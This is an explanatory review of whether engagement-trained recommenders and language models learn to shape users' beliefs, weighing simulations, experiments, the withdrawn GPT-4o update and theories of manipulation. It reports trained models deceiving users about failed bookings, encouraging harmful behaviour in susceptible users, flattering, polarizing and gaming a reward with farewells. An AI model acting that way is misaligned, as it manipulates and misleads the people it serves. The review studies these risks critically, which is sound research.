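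The method can't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the nurse example, a worried nurse is worth more to the system than a calm one even at a discount factor of 0.3, so the incentive exists. But the system still shows her ordinary items, because the expected gain is smaller than the 2 minutes it would lose today. The incentive disappears only at a discount factor of 0, when her later minutes don't count. You can probably draw a path through the user's beliefs for any real recommender trained on long-term engagement, so finding one is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of what the system will do.

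Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly distinguish two senses of what they call user tampering. Tampering is "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by influencing the user's opinions. The system "exploits" it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. By this test, the system that frightens the nurse at 0.9 exploits user tampering. If alarming items could never worry anyone, the same training would have produced a system that shows a calm user ordinary items, since they bring 10 minutes instead of 8.

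### How far ahead real systems look

Many recommenders don't seem to satisfy the first premise. They predict how a user will react to each item and rank items by that prediction, as X's published formula does. *RecoMind* (2025) describes industrial systems as relying on supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict an outcome, and calls a move to reinforcement learning costly and risky. Its own method for making that move aims to improve results within a session. A system rewarded only for what happens within a session gets no reward if worry brings the nurse back to the app next week.

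But companies do care whether people come back, and some have built this into the ranking. Carroll and colleagues cite work on reinforcement learning by YouTube and Meta. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, a site where people collect and save pictures, now uses in its home feed, related pictures, search and notifications. The engineers wanted more people to return, but return visits were hard to train on directly because they are rare, come late, and depend on much more than any one recommendation. So they looked for behavior within a session that predicts returning.

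Pinterest's engineers started with people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The engineers examined what these people had done on the day between those two periods. Saving pictures and following one related picture to the next predicted the change, but glancing at a lot of different things did not, after the engineers controlled for how much each person had seen. They now reward a recommendation for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it during the session, giving less weight to later ones.

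In tests lasting three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots in this way raised the number of sessions in which people did something meaningful by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The gains were small, but they show that a company can train a ranking system to bring users back without rebuilding it around reinforcement learning.

Another of Pinterest's rewards comes closer to changing the user. The engineers believed that people return partly because they take up new interests, so they doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a picture unlike anything in their established interests. The share of weekly users active in two or more areas of interest then rose by 0.18%. Most people would probably find this harmless, and an interest in pottery isn't a belief about the world. But it does show that the reasoning behind the argument isn't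 far-fetched, since the engineers similarly expected that broadening people's interests would keep them coming back.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, even a recommender trained only on immediate engagement pushed users' preferences in one direction, though less than one trained on long-term engagement. This shift would be a side effect, because the training did not reward the recommender for any later engagement the shift might bring. The researchers note that nobody has yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

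### Selection without a plan

Saying that a system frightens the nurse because fear increases engagement suggests that the system plans. A planning system would contain a model of the nurse, use it to predict how each item would affect her, and choose the sequence with the highest predicted total engagement. It could find a tactic that nobody had tried.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same behavior in software that has no concept of fear or of a city. In Q-learning, a common method, the software keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation and updates it after each outcome. If alarming items shown to users who behave like the calm nurse tend to be followed by weeks of heavier use, the estimate for showing those items rises. In simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a system of this kind learned to polarize its simulated users.

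Testing can also lead a company to a system that shapes beliefs, even if its software counts only the current day's minutes. Suppose engineers compare two versions of a ranking formula on people like the nurse. One version shows ordinary items, and people use it for 10 minutes a day. The other happens to show alarming items, and average use rises from 8 minutes on the first day to 11.6 on the second and 14.1 on the third, as more users become worried. After two days, the ordinary version is slightly ahead, with 20 minutes per person to 19.6. After four weeks, the alarming version is ahead by 520 minutes to 280. Engineers who stopped the test after a day or two would keep the ordinary version, but after a month they would keep the alarming one and might never learn why it did better.

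In this case, the test sets the horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their definition for a single trained system, but it also applies to a company and its software together. If alarming items had no effect on beliefs, the ordinary version would have won the same test, so the choice exploited the change in people's beliefs. Nobody planned this, and an outsider who searched the code or the engineers' emails would find no intention to frighten people.

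Selection, unlike planning, can only keep what somebody has already tried or what has happened by accident. A system that has always shown calm users ordinary items has no data on how alarming ones would affect them over a month. Temporary changes can supply such data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a campaign to promote certain content can change a feed even after the campaign ends. During the campaign, the system collects responses to items it would otherwise have shown less often, and it keeps using what it learned. According to this account, the system discovers preferences that people already had, and engagement stays higher because the feed suits them better. A week of heavy coverage of a real crime could have the same effect on the nurse's feed. It could also make her worried, and the system would learn from her responses in either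 case.

### Does worry bring people back or drive them away?

The premise that some beliefs raise later engagement is easiest to doubt in the case of fear, because people often say that bad news puts them off. Click data suggest that it doesn't. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 experiments run by Upworthy, a site known for its clickbait, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In each experiment, Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same story, chosen at random, and counted the clicks.

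Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because the headlines in each experiment were for the same story, the wording must have made the difference. The effect is small, since the average headline got 139 clicks for every 10,000 times it appeared and one more negative word would have added about three. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people also pass bad news on, and notes that this would give journalists a reason to produce more of it.

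This supports the argument less than it seems to. The most common negative words in the headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and a reader can click on an awful story without being afraid. More importantly, a click shows how a person responds to the current item, while the premise is about how changes in her beliefs affect what she does later. In the worked example, the calm nurse spends less time on alarming items than on ordinary ones, but frightening her still increases her overall engagement.

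The appeal may also wear off. Robertson and colleagues found that later Upworthy stories got far fewer clicks than early ones, and they suggest the style worked best while it was new. That would matter a great deal for a strategy that takes months to work.

Surveys on news avoidance support the objection. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) reports that 42% of people across 48 countries and territories say they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* lists reasons people gave a year earlier, including the news's effect on their mood (39%) and feeling overwhelmed (31%). If frightening news makes people feel bad and they stay away as a result, a system that counted return visits would learn to show less of it.

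Both findings can be true of the same person. The nurse might click on the worst headline she sees every time she opens the app, but open it less often because it leaves her miserable. A system that maximized clicks would show her more bad news, while one that maximized months of use would show her less.

But avoiding the news is different from leaving a feed. Mitali Mukherjee, who directs the Reuters Institute, calls avoidance "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour", so some of the 42% may still see plenty of news. Others may skip the television bulletin but keep scrolling. In 30 of the 48 places surveyed, more people now get news from social media and video networks than from news sites and apps. Someone who gives up newspapers but keeps the feed relies on it for a larger share of what she knows about her city, which gives the ranking system more control over her picture of the city.

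The survey figures also can't be compared directly with the 9.6% daily loss in the worked example. At that rate, half of all worried users would leave within a week, and nothing in the surveys suggests that people abandon their apps so quickly. But for a system with a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1% of worried users a day is enough to make frightening them counterproductive. Half would then leave in about ten weeks, which is plausible.

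There is little direct evidence on whether worried people use a feed more. The studies of New Jersey schoolchildren and Swedish news readers suggest that they might, but neither concerned a ranked feed. However, Piccardi's team removed nearly all hostile posts from people's feeds without clearly reducing their use of X. Hostility isn't the same as danger, but this result is a reason not to assume that whatever upsets people also keeps them using a feed.

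### Whether training could detect such a small effect

Most measured effects of media on belief are small, and the Italian television reform took more than a year to fully affect concern about crime. A system learning from engagement has to distinguish this influence from everything else that affects whether people open an app, such as the weather, a new job or a football match. If it can't, the last premise fails even if the other three are true.

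Large platforms, however, have enough data to detect small effects. Suppose that an alarming item has only a 2.2% chance of worrying someone, which is roughly the point at which frightening people becomes worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. Average use the next day would then rise by 0.22 minutes, or 13 seconds. If the time people spend has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a test would need about 73,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is a small test for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Wang and colleagues detected a 0.1% rise in weekly users in experiments on 1.5% of Pinterest's traffic.

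Slow effects are a more serious problem than small ones. If the chance of becoming worried is 1% per item, a four-week test will favor the ordinary version, by 280 minutes to 266, because too few people become worried before the test ends. Yet a system with a discount factor of 0.99 would do better with alarming items, since at that horizon any chance above 0.2% is enough. A company judging by monthly tests would therefore never select for some slow effects that would increase engagement in the long run. If cultivation is as gradual as Gerbner thought, much of it could be too slow for such tests to select.

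Proxies like Pinterest's can shorten the delay, but only for effects that appear early in what the proxy measures. If worry made the nurse read longer the same evening, a reward for long sessions would reinforce alarming items at once. But if worry only brought her back more often the next month, a reward for saves and downloads would miss it. Engineers also sometimes keep measuring after the first results. At Pinterest, a penalty for recommendations that people opened and closed within a second at first improved the home feed's overall figures, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were drifting away. The engineers then shortened the cutoff to half a second for those users, and the decline stopped. A company that keeps measuring this way could also find slow effects of belief without recognizing them as such.

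### Users who push back

The nurse can respond too. If she skips every robbery report, the system will stop predicting that she will spend time on them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game between users and an engagement-maximizing algorithm. One kind of item is tempting and holds people for longer, while another is worth more to some of them. Users can decide whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay.

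Suppose tempting items hold the nurse for 20 minutes and worthwhile ones for 10. She has to refuse the tempting ones more than half the time to bring their average below 10 minutes. With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm toward what they want, while users who don't look far enough ahead end up serving its objective. Giving people a low-effort way to signal disapproval, such as an extra button, reduces how far ahead they need to look.

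In this model, people's interests stay fixed during a session, so the nurse always knows which items are worth her time. Belief shaping could take away that knowledge. Once she is convinced that her bus route is dangerous, she will see the robbery reports as the most useful items on her screen instead of a temptation, and she won't want to refuse them.

### Reassurance and dependence

Nothing in the four premises mentions fear. They predict that a system will favor whichever beliefs bring in the most engagement, and these may be quite different for different people and products. Suppose that worried users quit at 15% a day, so that at a discount factor of 0.9 a worried nurse is worth only 85, less than a calm one. Suppose also that some items lead her to think that other news sources can't be trusted. She then spends 14 minutes a day on the app instead of 10, and quits at only 1% a day:

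reliant = 14 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 128

This is above the 107.4 needed to make changing her beliefs worthwhile, if these items also lose 2 minutes and work 30% of the time. So the system would make her dependent on it instead of changing how afraid she is, and she might feel perfectly content.

Reassurance can also keep people engaged. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating its user's feelings, even if this delays real progress. A man who fears his neighbors might talk longest with an assistant that agrees with him. A woman worried about a lump might come back every evening to one that tells her it is probably nothing. Believing she is safe could harm her far more than fearing the bus harms the nurse.

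Sometimes the belief that best keeps a person engaged will be true. If a nurse is about to delete the app because she thinks the whole city is falling apart, showing her how few passengers are robbed helps keep her using it. A system that had learned this would be making her beliefs more accurate while shaping them to keep her engaged.

This makes the argument more general but harder to test. If a rise in fear, a fall in fear and a growing distrust of newspapers would all fit it, then finding one of them in a company's users proves very little. Gerbner's theory had the same problem once it could explain differences in either direction. To test the argument on a particular feed, researchers would first have to establish which beliefs lead people to use the feed more. They could then check whether the ranking had moved toward items that produce those beliefs, and whether it would have done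 so anyway because people liked the items.

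## Experiments in which trained systems learned to influence people

Most experiments testing this argument have used simulated users, because researchers can read a simulated user's opinions directly from the program and can't harm anyone. The drawback is that someone has to write the rule for how those opinions change. Newer studies have trained language models on responses from real people, but few measured what those people believed.

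### Early simulations

A recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users. It can also do so by changing them or driving some away, so that those who remain are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether training for immediate results prevents a recommender from changing its audience in these ways.

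In one test, the software plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Software that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the software often cooperated, though each copy still learned only from the current round's reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better later, so the replacement step tended to keep them.

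The game has the same structure as the example of the nurse and the alarming items. The results confirm that selecting among versions can make software act as if it had a longer horizon than it does. Even without selection, a short horizon is not a complete safeguard, since Q-learning with a horizon of one round kept cooperating in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so it often cooperated in the same round that it received the points for having cooperated the round before.

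Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site whose recommender had to predict which article a user would click. With population-based training, users' interests drifted further and faster, and the audience shifted more quickly toward a single type of user. But users changed under ordinary training too, because the researchers had programmed the simulation so that showing an article always raised interest in its topic. The experiment could therefore only show that population-based training increased the change. The increase appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so stronger systems may show this effect even when weaker ones don't.

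### A recommender that polarized its users

The Q-learning simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, first released in 2021, represents each user by three numbers, the chances of clicking a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. A "strong left" user starts at 40%, 10% and 10%, a "moderate left" user at 30%, 25% and 10%, and a centrist at 20%, 40% and 20%. Two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones.

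A session lasts 30 recommendations. The software earns one point for each click, and its discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start. It has a record of how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked, but no access to the three numbers.

One rule allows recommendations to change the user. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking left-wing articles, which is capped at 75%, by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists never change.

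After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 sessions with each user. In the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, the software showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. It then returned to left-wing articles for the rest of the session and got more clicks than it could have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same pattern with four users who had not appeared in training. Centrists mostly got centrist articles throughout, which suggests that the software used the strategy only on people it could change.

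### How much the simulation's rule decided

The polarization rule draws on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing a lot of material from the other side can make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that they simplified it greatly. In their simulation, every partisan reacts this way, the effect never wears off, and nobody can leave, whereas a real reader might close the app after eight articles in a row from the other side.

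Under these rules, the software gets more clicks by polarizing people unless the effect of each article is tiny. If it showed the strong left user only left-wing articles, it would get 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing article multiplied the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by 1.1, seven of them would raise that chance from 40% to the ceiling of 75% and bring in 0.7 clicks themselves. The other 23 recommendations would then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. Even a single right-wing article would increase the total if it raised the chance from 40% to just over 41%.

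So the rule determined the best strategy in advance, and the experiment showed that Q-learning can find it from clicks alone. This supports the premise that training can discover such a connection, but it can't show that one exists in real users. The same is true of the recommenders built by Carroll and colleagues, whose simulated users were also designed to be changeable.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their software with a much cruder recommender, which picked articles at random for the first third of a session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, and got about as many clicks. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarizing strategy even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. But it also means the polarizing strategy gained very few extra clicks. A company's software can't train on the same five users over and over, and its training might never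 detect such a small advantage.

Evidence from real recommenders is thin. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement learning changed watch time on YouTube by less than 1% in live tests. YouTube measured viewing, so the figures can't show whether any of the gain came from changing what viewers thought.

Newer simulations use language models to simulate the users, so researchers don't have to write a rule for how an article changes a reader. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes several of these simulations. They mostly compare recommendation methods that the researchers chose, which can't show whether training a system for engagement would produce a harmful method. It is also unclear whether a language model's opinions change the way a person's do.

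### Language models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

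| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Travel booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | Play down the risks so that the user would try it |
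| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also emerged in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The susceptible users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints. This model and the original showed no difference on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

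This kind of targeting would be very hard to detect in a study of beliefs. If a system made 2% of its users more fearful by a full standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, average fear would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a study would need about 39,000 people in each group.

The advice setting comes closest to belief shaping as an instrumental strategy. When the model made smoking sound harmless, the simulated user tried it, enjoyed it, and gave later replies better ratings. The model misrepresented a danger in the outside world, but made it seem smaller rather than larger. However, Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and they measured whether the simulated user tried the harmful thing, not what it believed.

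In the booking setting, the model sometimes made the outside world seem less inviting. When the booking tool failed, it might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Admitting the failure would have brought a bad rating, so training reinforced discouraging the trip. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer people away from the trip instead, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

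Harmful behavior was no more common when the researchers trained over horizons of up to ten steps than with one or two, because the training became unstable at longer horizons. Methods for training language models over many steps have improved a great deal since 2024, so this result may be out of date.

The main weakness is that no real person gave any of the ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that did use people, and it found that training on human approval could lead models to mislead human judges on factual and coding questions. Those judges worked for the researchers, though, and a model usually has no information it could use to target a paid judge.

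### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each task, 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions, and training reinforced the version that most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for several kinds of harmful content. These are the shares it flagged before and after training with that variant:

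| What the checker looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

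El and Zou correctly report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, but this amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training and still beat the untrained model's posts in 52.4% of comparisons, so winning readers over didn't require false claims. The other increases in the table are mostly small but consistent, and they occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

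One of El and Zou's examples exaggerates a danger. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. The model may have learned to alarm people, or it may have rounded the number carelessly. El and Zou didn't check whether posts became more alarming overall.

Each simulated reader chose a text only once, so a model could gain nothing by changing what the reader believed. It could only learn which wording readers would choose immediately, as Upworthy did when it compared headlines. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the appeal carries over to real readers, but not that anyone came to believe something false.

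### Training on real people's responses

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used training to change real people's opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most of them discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 other conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

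With two open models from Meta, this procedure increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points. The smaller model went from shifting opinion by about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

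These results support the premise that what a system shows people can change their beliefs, and show that a system can be trained to choose the replies that change them most. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point, so the system needed little information about the people it talked to. But Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded changes in opinion directly. A system rewarded for engagement would first have to learn that changing opinions increases engagement. The study also measured opinions on political issues, not estimates of risk.

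Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded approval instead and tested the result on users of Meta's AI assistant. Users can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about one in a thousand. The engineers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, which made hearts a proxy for return visits, like saved pictures at Pinterest. They trained a large Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

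The version with the most weight on hearts got 1.28 hearts per thousand replies instead of 1.0. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In some conversations the model said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still writing.

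The model had learned to use cheerful farewells as a shortcut to reward, and Han and colleagues suggest that ending conversations early could reduce engagement in the long run. The companion apps did the opposite when users tried to leave. This result is some evidence against the argument about beliefs. If a cheerful farewell raises the reward immediately, a model will probably learn to use one long before it learns to change someone's view of the world for a reward that comes a month later. The engineers also warn that return visits are much harder to predict than hearts. However, they examined tone, length and farewells, not users' beliefs, so they could have missed a slower effect.

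### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside an experiment is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

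OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and user trial. It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

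This is good evidence that a leading company can unintentionally train and select a model that tells people what they want to hear. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were responsible, because several things changed at once. OpenAI also didn't report how often the model behaved this way or whether anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who already feared his neighbors might have become more convinced that he was right to, but a few days is too short for cultivation.

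### Beliefs about danger

None of these systems learned to make people think the outside world was more dangerous so that they would use it more. There may be no published experiment in which a system did. But most of these experiments gave the system no way to profit from such a strategy:

| Study | Users | What earned the reward | Could changing the user earn more later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Simulated | Predicting clicks | Yes, through selection among copies |
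| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated | Clicks | Yes, over 30 recommendations |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Good ratings | Only within a short conversation |
| El and Zou | Simulated | Winning a comparison | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real | Predicted change in opinion | No, the change itself earned the reward |
| Han and colleagues | Real | Hearts, helpfulness and safety | No, each reply earned its own reward |
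| OpenAI | Real | Ratings and other signals | Unknown |

Only the two recommender simulations let a system benefit, over a long series of recommendations, from having changed its users. Those simulated users had interests and probabilities of clicking but no beliefs about danger, so the absence of a system that frightened its users is weak evidence that training wouldn't produce one.

The closest evidence from real conversations is in *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during a week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made something up in a way that could severely distort the user's view of reality. Some of these users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and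 over dozens of exchanges the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or moving away.

The researchers also found that, in a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more thumbs-up than the average conversation. Training on such ratings might therefore reinforce replies that confirm a user's fears. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably prevent this, since it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

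But the study only observed conversations, so it can't show that training on ratings caused the replies. In some of the severe cases, the assistant told people they were prophets, which has nothing to do with danger. And the people who felt persecuted were usually already suspicious, but if the argument about engagement is right, a system would also frighten people who had felt safe.

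## When shaping beliefs is manipulation, and how it can be limited

A feed can help people who felt safe by alarming them. If a city finds lead in its tap water, residents have good reason to worry, and a feed that spreads the news improves their beliefs. Every system that selects what people see will change their beliefs in some direction, because it has to show something first. Calling a change a distortion requires a baseline for comparison, which can be a picture of the world or the course of a person's beliefs.

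### Four baselines

The calculation of the nurse's selection weight used a proportional sample as its baseline. In such a sample, each kind of event appears in proportion to how often it happens, so a reader who takes it at face value correctly estimates how common each kind is. But a proportional sample rarely includes rare dangers. If a warning about the tap water, which nearly everyone would want at the top of their feed, is one of the 10,000 things that happen in the nurse's city in a month, a proportional feed of 119 items has about a 1.2% chance of including it.

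The baseline also depends on what is counted. Violence made up 1% of the things worth reporting, but would make up about 0.03% if 300,000 uneventful bus rides were counted too. A feed can give a rare danger extra attention without distorting anyone's estimate of how common it is, as long as it includes the frequency. For example, a water warning can appear on every screen without misleading anyone if it includes the fact that the last warning was nine years ago.

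A chronological feed is easier to produce and requires no predictions about the user, but it favors whoever posts most often and whatever happened just before the user looked. The nurse takes her break at 3 a.m., when the newest posts come from a police account and from people leaving bars. A day-shift colleague who follows the same accounts sees school concerts and roadworks, and neither feed is a sensible standard for judging the other.

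A third baseline is what a person would choose on reflection. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest asking people directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and factoring the answer into the ranking. They warn that granting some of these wishes may be wrong. A man might decide on reflection that he wants to see every crime by an immigrant and no crime by anyone else. A feed that followed that wish would give him a false picture of who commits crimes.

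The fourth baseline is how beliefs would have changed without the system, but "without" can mean several things. Carroll and colleagues mention random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all. With no platform, the nurse might watch local television news and become more frightened than she is now, so by that standard her crime-filled feed would count as calming her. Using this baseline also means accepting whatever would have happened anyway. Someone who grows up among people who think vaccines are poison would probably keep believing it, and a system that changed their mind would count as distorting their beliefs.

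The proportional sample is the best of the four baselines for estimating risk, because it is the only one that depends on what actually happens. For second-order beliefs, the choice of baseline is partly moral, because no statistic gives the right amount of trust or fear. A distortion, such as a misplaced street on a map, is not necessarily manipulation.

### What makes influence manipulative

Some ranking is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes a similar point with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A passenger who pushes a rival for a job off the train to make him late for the interview can't defend himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

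In an influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. They describe online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They think the damage to autonomy is worse than any financial loss. The usual counterexamples are nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which many people call manipulative although they are easy to notice. A teenager who nags for a phone, for example, does not hide the nagging or its purpose. Defenders can reply that the exhausted parent knows why she is buying the phone, so the decision is still hers.

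Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. Almost nothing would count if manipulation had to bypass reasoning altogether, as people once imagined subliminal advertising could, but counting any appeal to something other than reason would include dressing up for a job interview. Robert Noggle's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with accounts of manipulation as trickery, lies between these extremes. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For instance, beliefs should be true, and people should give most attention to what matters most for the choice they face.

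The standard for attention explains how true reports can be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The listener learns nothing false but gives the crashes far too much weight.

Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use, but don't settle on a single definition. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the system's reward in training. Intent exists if one can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how the influence serves its objective, which doesn't require the software to have a mind. Covertness is how unaware people are of the influence, and harm means that the influence leaves them worse off. Carroll and colleagues consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. When people know about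 an influence, they call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't.

One possible test of intent is whether the system would behave differently if its recommendations had no effect on people's opinions, which is close to the test Kasirzadeh and Evans use for user tampering. A policy that had learned to frighten the nurse would behave differently, but a formula that ranks reports of robberies highly because people argue in the comments would not.

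*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, which draws on work by the philosopher Michael Klenk, proposes that manipulative influence doesn't have to be intended, only non-accidental. A system's function can make influence non-accidental, just as a person's plan can. One example is YouTube's recommender, whose function is to maximize engagement. *Rethinking Manipulation* presents this idea as part of the "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative if it serves to get a result and nobody cares whether it gives people good reasons.

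### A frightening feed, a health warning and an accident

These accounts give different verdicts on three cases:

| Account | True but frightening feed | Graphic warning on a cigarette packet | Formula that frightens people by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if it exploits a weakness without the user noticing | Not manipulative | Unclear, because nobody is targeting the user |
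| Faulty beliefs, emotions or attention | Manipulative if someone is trying to cause them | Not manipulative if the fear fits the danger | Not manipulative |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | Manipulative if training found that fear pays and users are worse off | Not manipulative, because smokers know its purpose | Not manipulative, because there is no intent |
| Indifference | Manipulative if only engagement counts | Not manipulative if the agency cares about smokers' reasons | Manipulative |

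A public health campaign can still be manipulative. Suppose a vaccination campaign shows only young adults dying of a disease, when 95% of those who die of it are over 70. Every death is real, and the campaign's purpose is obvious. But the campaigners hide how they chose the cases, and a healthy 25-year-old will probably end up more afraid than the facts justify. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation if the campaigners know it will have that effect. Even if the lives it saves justify the campaign, it is still manipulation.

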